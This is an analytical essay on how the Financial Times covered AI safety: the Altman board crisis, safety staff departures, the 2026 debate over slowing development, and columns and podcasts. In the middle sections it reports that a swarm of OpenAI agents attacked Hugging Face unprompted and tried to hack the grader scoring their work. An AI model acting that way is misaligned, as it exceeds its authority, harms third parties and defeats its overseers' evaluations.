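The reason for the dismissal was much harder to report, because investors and Altman's allies had strong incentives to brief journalists while the directors said almost nothing. Much of the early coverage, including the FT's, described the affair as part of a wider split between people who feared AI and people who wanted to sell it quickly. OpenAI's chief operating officer told staff that weekend that the cause was a breakdown in communication and had nothing to do with safety practices. In March 2024 the company,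 in its summary of a law firm's review, likewise attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust.

Later testimony suggested that the denial was too simple. Helen Toner, a director who had voted to remove Altman, said in May 2024 that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who had also voted for the dismissal, testified in 2025 that he had sent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. Safety was therefore part of the dispute, but mainly because directors did not trust what Altman told them about it. The press gave a good account of the campaign to reinstate him long before it could explain why the board had removed him.

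### Departures and the dispute over slowing down

Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's alignment team together, left the company in May 2024. The FT was one of many outlets to cover their departures. The most damaging part of the story came from a public statement by Leike, who wrote that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Altman replied that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI broke up the team that month. Other senior safety staff left later that year, including John Schulman, another co-founder, who joined Anthropic.

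Departures are easy to verify, but the reasons for them are hard to establish. People leave for money, a better job or a rest, and a newspaper that lists their names together can suggest a shared motive that not all of them had. By August 2026, Axios reported, Heidecke had also left OpenAI, as had Sandhini Agarwal, who previously led safety teams there. Heidecke had responded to the FT's testing story little more than a year earlier, but his departure is not evidence that he had come to agree with it.

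In September 2026 the FT reported a rift at OpenAI and Anthropic over whether to slow AI development. Some disagreement was already public. In August OpenAI had paused some of its work on models, days after Anthropic argued that it did not need to pause if it followed its own safeguards. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that without the pause even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left. By mid-September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for slower progress, and Altman supported him. These events make a rift plausible, but they are little evidence of how deep it ran among employees, because the public statements came mostly from executives and outsiders.

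The other big story about the companies that month was that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were discussing a joint body to set safety standards. The FT does not appear to have broken it. International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast Discussed Creating a New Safety Body* (2026) credits The Information, an American technology publication.

### The limits of anonymous sourcing

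Anonymous sources are most useful when they describe something they did or saw. A tester knows how many days the work lasted, and a participant knows who was in the room in Geneva. Such claims are also the easiest to check later, because they can be compared with calendars, contracts and access logs. Sources are less useful on motives, since an employee may sincerely believe that competition shortened the tests without having been present when anyone set the schedule.

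Having eight sources makes it unlikely that one person invented or misremembered the story, though the number is less reassuring if all eight work closely together and share a grievance. Readers also can't tell from the total how many people supported each claim. The assertion that some testers had less than a week may have come from one or two sources. The FT could say how many sources supported each of its most important claims without identifying anyone. It could also say whether reporters had seen documents.

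The board crisis points to a harder problem, which is that reporters can use only what people are willing to tell them. More sources from the same side would not have explained the directors' decision. More interviews may also fail to show how divided a company is if unhappy employees talk to the press and contented ones do not. A staff survey or a record of internal votes would measure that division far better.

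## Columns, editorials and the Tech Tonic podcast

In September 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies publicly called for a slower pace, and the FT columnist John Thornhill argued that racing ahead would only hold the technology back. The paper also publishes people who think the danger is imaginary or exaggerated, or that others are worrying about the wrong one. QOSHE lists 44 FT articles on AI between early March and mid-June 2026. They include an essay by Argentina's president, Javier Milei, against premature regulation and, six days later, a column calling for a technological disarmament pact between the United States and China.

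### The September 2026 debate over slowing down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for going slower. First, AI was doing more and more of the work of building the next generation of AI, which had sped up progress since about the summer. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being told to. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned, could take over the entire internet.

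Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then try to negotiate an agreement with authoritarian states. Training would continue under this plan. He thought the pause that Hogarth and others had wanted in 2023 made little sense then, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones.

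Martin Wolf, the FT's chief economics commentator, had set out the dangers in a column of 10 June, three months before Amodei's essay. Wolf (2026), in *Por que o mundo precisa regulamentar a IA*, the column's Brazilian version, feared for basic human values, above all accountability. A court can jail a criminal executive but has no equivalent punishment for a computer program, so a company run entirely by AI, which Milei wanted to allow, would leave nobody to hold responsible. Wolf also feared specific disasters, such as cyberattacks and engineered pathogens, and general social upheaval. He adopted the historian Niall Ferguson's idea that two races drive AI, one among a few American companies and one between the United States and China, and that the second largely explains the first. On this view, Washington cannot restrain its own companies without a deal with Beijing. Wolf wanted the deal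 and thought regulation would very probably fail.

Wolf (2026), in *لماذا نحتاج إلى اتفاق عالمي لإدارة ثورة الذكاء الاصطناعي؟*, the Arabic version of a column published a week later, argued that owners and managers should face criminal and civil penalties for harm their AI does, and that new models should undergo testing similar to that for medicines, under rules that apply worldwide. He was much less sure about AI's effect on jobs. He cited an International Labour Organization finding that only 3.3 per cent of the world's employment is in the category most exposed to generative AI, but also the investor Vinod Khosla's forecast that AI will do 80 per cent of the work in 80 per cent of jobs. He concluded that uncertainty was a reason to prepare.

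The Arabic version in the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan omits part of the column's ending. The English version on the FT's Chinese site, *We have to manage the AI revolution*, warns of "an autocratic overthrow of democracy", adds that this is already happening, and says that much of the extra income and wealth must be shared. Al Bayan's readers learned only that they faced an enormous risk. The editors may have cut the passage for space, but it was the most political one in the column.

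Wolf's comparison with medicines is weaker than it looks because AI testers have no method comparable to a drug trial, which measures a defined effect in patients who resemble the eventual users. The AI Security Institute's chief scientist has conceded that testers lack such a method. A regulator who demanded the same standard of proof for AI would therefore either block most new models or approve them on weak evidence. A disarmament pact has a similar difficulty, because inspectors can count missiles but cannot easily tell a training run from other work in a data centre. Wolf did not explain in June how either side would check on the other.

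Events in September partly support Wolf's pessimism about regulation. According to Huxiu's *特朗普用“超级智能”取代“人工智能”, 难掩AI发展最尴尬的三个真相* (2026), the United States and China agreed on 26 September to set up a dialogue on AI, with another round planned for November. Three days later, President Trump signed a voluntary safety agreement with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, whose commitments included independent evaluations. These agreements are real progress, but they fall far short of a binding treaty.

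Thornhill wrote instead for readers who want AI to advance quickly. His column of 18 September ran in Singapore as The Straits Times' *Going faster will only slow AI down* (2026). It argues that weak safeguards make a disaster more likely, and that public fury after a disaster would lead politicians to overregulate AI and hold it back for years. The Arabic version, *التسرع يؤدي إلى إبطاء الذكاء الاصطناعي* (Thornhill, 2026), compares this to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, after which public fear stopped the building of new American plants for the rest of the century.

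Three Mile Island worsened the American nuclear industry's troubles more than it caused them, which weakens Thornhill's comparison. Orders for reactors had been collapsing since the mid-1970s, as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly, and after the accident utilities still finished dozens of reactors they had already started. But the comparison supports Thornhill in another way, because the accident released little radiation and still had large political effects. The Hugging Face attack also did little damage, and within months Amodei was citing it as a reason for limits.

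American voters have since turned against the industry without a disaster. Jim O'Neill, a former British Treasury minister and chairman of Goldman Sachs Asset Management, writes in *忽视了显而易见风险的AI投资者们* (2026) that on 3 November they backed limits on data centres by overwhelming margins in almost every place where the question was on the ballot. He thinks investors had ignored an obvious risk. The votes support Thornhill's claim that public patience is short. They are weaker evidence for his chain of events, because people were voting on what companies could build near their homes. His argument also has little force for readers who believe that nobody could control a superintelligence, because they would welcome years of delay.

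One argument Thornhill addressed from those who want faster AI development is that the leading companies secretly want regulation because it would shut out smaller rivals. He granted that this might be partly true, but answered that nobody lets drug companies sell untested medicines merely because licensing hampers competition. He added that the real challengers may be makers of reliable, specialised models, who could easily comply. That holds if the rules are lighter for specialised models, but a start-up with a general-purpose model would still have to pay for tests whose cost would be trivial for a large company.

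Lex, the FT's financial commentary column, had reported some evidence against the charge in June 2025. FT Chinese's *It is time AI started to play by the rules* backed a New York bill that would make large developers plan against mass casualties, withhold models that posed an unreasonable risk and report incidents within three days. A lobby group founded by Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, wanted to exempt every developer with $50 billion or less in AI revenue, which would have spared OpenAI, Meta and Google. So at least one of OpenAI's backers was trying to exempt the biggest companies from the rules. New York's governor signed an amended version of the bill that December.

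The other reply is that America must beat China. Thornhill answered that technology is not a zero-sum game and that any American lead will be temporary. He cited the analyst Dan Wang, who thinks Beijing may be happy to let the Americans take the first risks, learn from their mistakes and then apply the technology more widely. The AI Security Institute found only a short lag in Chinese models' cyber abilities, which fits Thornhill's argument well. His argument works best for commerce, where a latecomer can copy. In cyber warfare, a lead of a few months might be enough to do lasting harm, and if AI has begun to improve itself, as Amodei says, the leader could extend its lead.

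Thornhill gauged public opinion from a new poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, in which 60 per cent of Americans favoured regulating AI and only 7 per cent agreed with Trump that speed should come before safety rules. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, founded the project to strengthen American competitiveness, so it had no obvious motive to exaggerate support for caution. But people can want rules without wanting slower progress, and it's easy to favour regulation when a poll doesn't mention its possible drawbacks.

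### What the editorial board asked for

Unlike Wolf and Thornhill, the editorial board speaks for the newspaper, and in the spring of 2026 it asked for less than a treaty or a slowdown. On 17 April, after Anthropic judged its Mythos model too dangerous for general release, the board wrote that America was trusting the industry too much to police itself. On 27 May it called a White House order on testing frontier models a significant first step towards preventing a "Chernobyl moment" in AI.

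By then, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), the White House had invited the heads of the big AI companies to a signing ceremony for the order and called it off about three hours beforehand, even though the order claimed no mandatory powers. The White House released a version on 2 June, six days after the editorial. Under this version, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*, officials will measure models' cyber abilities in a classified process, and developers may choose to give the government access 30 days before release. This was roughly the first step the editorial board wanted. Since officials had drafted the order before the editorial appeared, the timing is no evidence that the FT influenced them.

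Two weeks later the board attacked the White House for capricious controls on Anthropic. The day before, an FT opinion article had called Washington's suspension of access to Mythos a gift to China. The board's two editorials are consistent if it wants the government to test powerful models under rules that companies know in advance. Over these weeks the government's behaviour changed more than the board's demand did, moving from too little oversight to unpredictable oversight.

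In March the editorial board called limits on lethal autonomous weapons urgent, and in May it told readers to get used to text written by machines. On 10 June it dismissed Trump's plan for a fund to share the gains from AI as good politics but bad economics. A week later Wolf wrote that a good part of those gains must be shared. The two positions don't strictly conflict, because a government could share the gains through taxes instead. None of the seven editorials between March and June had a headline calling for slower development. Four months is too short to show whether the board's outlook has changed since 2023.

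### Sceptics and critics of present harms

In October 2023 the FT interviewed Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and the best-known sceptic of AI risk, under the headline "AI will never threaten humans, says top AI scientist". LeCun said that existing models could not really reason or plan and did not understand how the world works. He thought it was premature to debate extinction until somebody could design a system that learned as well as a cat. He also denied that intelligence brings a desire to dominate, pointing out that the cleverest people are seldom the most powerful. He accused companies that asked for regulation of trying to shut out competitors.

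LeCun's low opinion of what language models could do has not held up. OpenAI's agents coordinated their attack on Hugging Face and, by Amodei's account, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. His point about domination has held up better, since the agents were also trying to hack the "grader" that scored their work, which looks more like cheating in an exam than a bid for power. But a system can do great damage while trying to get a good score. LeCun has since left Meta to start a company that builds world models, which are meant to learn how physical reality works, so he now has a financial interest in the view that language models will fall short.

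Another group of critics thinks that talk of extinction distracts from harm already under way. Thornhill weighed their case soon after Hogarth's essay appeared in 2023, in a column that Today in the Markets reposted as *Keeping ultra-intelligent machines docile is the challenge of our age*. The computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, the linguist Emily Bender and their co-author Angelina McMillan-Major had warned that large models concentrate corporate power, deepen inequality and pollute public information. Thornhill wanted policymakers to take both sets of fears seriously. He wrote that existing regulators could enforce the law on privacy, competition and human rights now, while governments debated more radical measures for the long term. He called Hogarth's CERN-like agency a smart idea but found it hard to imagine how anyone could create it quickly.

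In that column Thornhill wrote that the safety camp tends to see the technology itself as the problem, while the ethics camp looks at the society and economy around it. By September 2026 he had moved towards the second view. Citing Andrew Strait, a former researcher at the British institute, he argued that the danger comes from how companies choose to train, design and release their models. He was applying to catastrophic harms much the same argument that Gebru and Bender had made for years about present ones.

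In May 2026, after the White House cancelled its signing ceremony, FT Chinese's guest essay *How to close AI's accountability loophole* made a related case. The essay, by the former head of the national AI office under President Biden, argued that elected officials, rather than whichever companies move fastest, should govern new technologies. Other articles that spring dealt with chatbots that feed users' delusions by agreeing with them, and with deepfakes, which people now detect little better than chance. These writers have an advantage over anyone arguing about superintelligence because they can point to people already harmed.

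The FT's columns have doubted the industry's forecasts, as one would expect of a financial newspaper. FT Chinese's *Beware AI euphoria* questioned the air of inevitability around predictions such as the fund manager ARK Invest's, that AI would add $40 trillion to the world economy by 2030. In *AI's double bubble trouble*, Thornhill challenged investors who distinguish a "good" industrial bubble from a "bad" speculative one, and thought AI was very likely both. FT Chinese's *Humans still matter more than AI in finance* cited a survey in which only 45 per cent of businesses said AI was delivering the results they had hoped for, though the columnist acknowledged that this might reflect a time lag.

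Thornhill's bubble column appeared in October 2025, and the boom continued for another year. According to O'Neill, AI shares fell heavily the day after the November 2026 elections, but that is not yet a crash. Lex judged in March 2026 that the biggest spenders on data centres might never make their money back but would almost certainly survive. A crash would prove little about safety. The internet kept spreading after investors lost fortunes on internet companies in 2000.

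Forecasts about jobs are harder to settle. FT Chinese's *Pity the policymakers in the AI jobs tsunami* compared a warning from the head of the International Monetary Fund, who likened AI's effect on work to a tsunami, with a study of 25,000 workers in 7,000 Danish workplaces. The researchers found almost no effect on pay or hours. This is good evidence against predictions made in 2023, but it is of little use for predicting 2027 because the data came from the first two years of chatbots, before companies had agents that could work unsupervised for long periods.

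### Tech Tonic

Murgia and Thornhill covered the dispute over existential risk at greater length in *Superintelligent AI*, a five-part series of the Financial Times' Tech Tonic podcast that began on 14 November 2023. The first episode, "The Doomers", was about how close anyone was to building human-level AI and whether a superintelligence could threaten humanity's existence. Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award with LeCun, was worried, but LeCun was not. The third guest, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had been warning of the danger for more than two decades and had written that year that building superhuman AI would most likely kill everyone on Earth.

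The title borrowed a word that LeCun and others use to mock people like Yudkowsky, but the programme's notes were even-handed. They included free links to Hogarth's essay, the LeCun interview and a sceptical article on generative AI, as the Financial Times' *Superintelligent AI* page shows. They also invited listeners to register for the FT's own AI summit, which opened the next day.

In the second episode, "The Utopians", the Financial Times hosts asked why companies that fear human-level AI are building it, and how governments might regulate them. They put these questions to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, Dan Hendrycks, founder of the Center for AI Safety, LeCun and Bender. OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman three days after the series began, and the episode notes link to the paper's account of that weekend.

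The fourth episode, "Transhumanism etc.", was about where these ambitions came from. Anders Sandberg of Oxford University explained the ideas that a group of futurists called the Extropians had exchanged on a mailing list in the early 1990s. Connor Leahy, co-founder of the AI safety company Conjecture, and Gebru told the Financial Times why the group's continuing influence worried them. They shared this concern even though Leahy thinks advanced AI could wipe out humanity and the institute Gebru founded dismisses such fears as hype.

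The hosts gave each side of the disagreement a serious advocate, then moved from whether the danger is real to who believes in it and why. This was fairer than interviewing only alarmed insiders. But the series still started from superintelligence, so Bender and Gebru had to spend their time on a question they consider the wrong one.

In 2026, Tech Tonic ran "Artificial Intimacy", a six-part series in which Cristina Criddle reported on people's attachments to machines. Dorian Mister tried to save his AI wife from an update to ChatGPT, and Michael Bommer, who was dying, made an AI version of himself to remain after his death. In another episode, Criddle followed a widower whose companion robot had made him much less lonely, and asked whether officials who test such devices are outsourcing care for vulnerable people.

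"AI Labs", the five-part series that followed, covered Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI and Meta in turn. Murad Ahmed, the technology news editor, began by asking whether Anthropic could win the race and still claim to be the good guys. Most of the later episodes were about who was ahead, who was catching up and what it was costing them. Ahmed's guests were FT journalists who know the companies well, but the series had no guest like Bengio or Bender to ask whether anyone should be racing at all.
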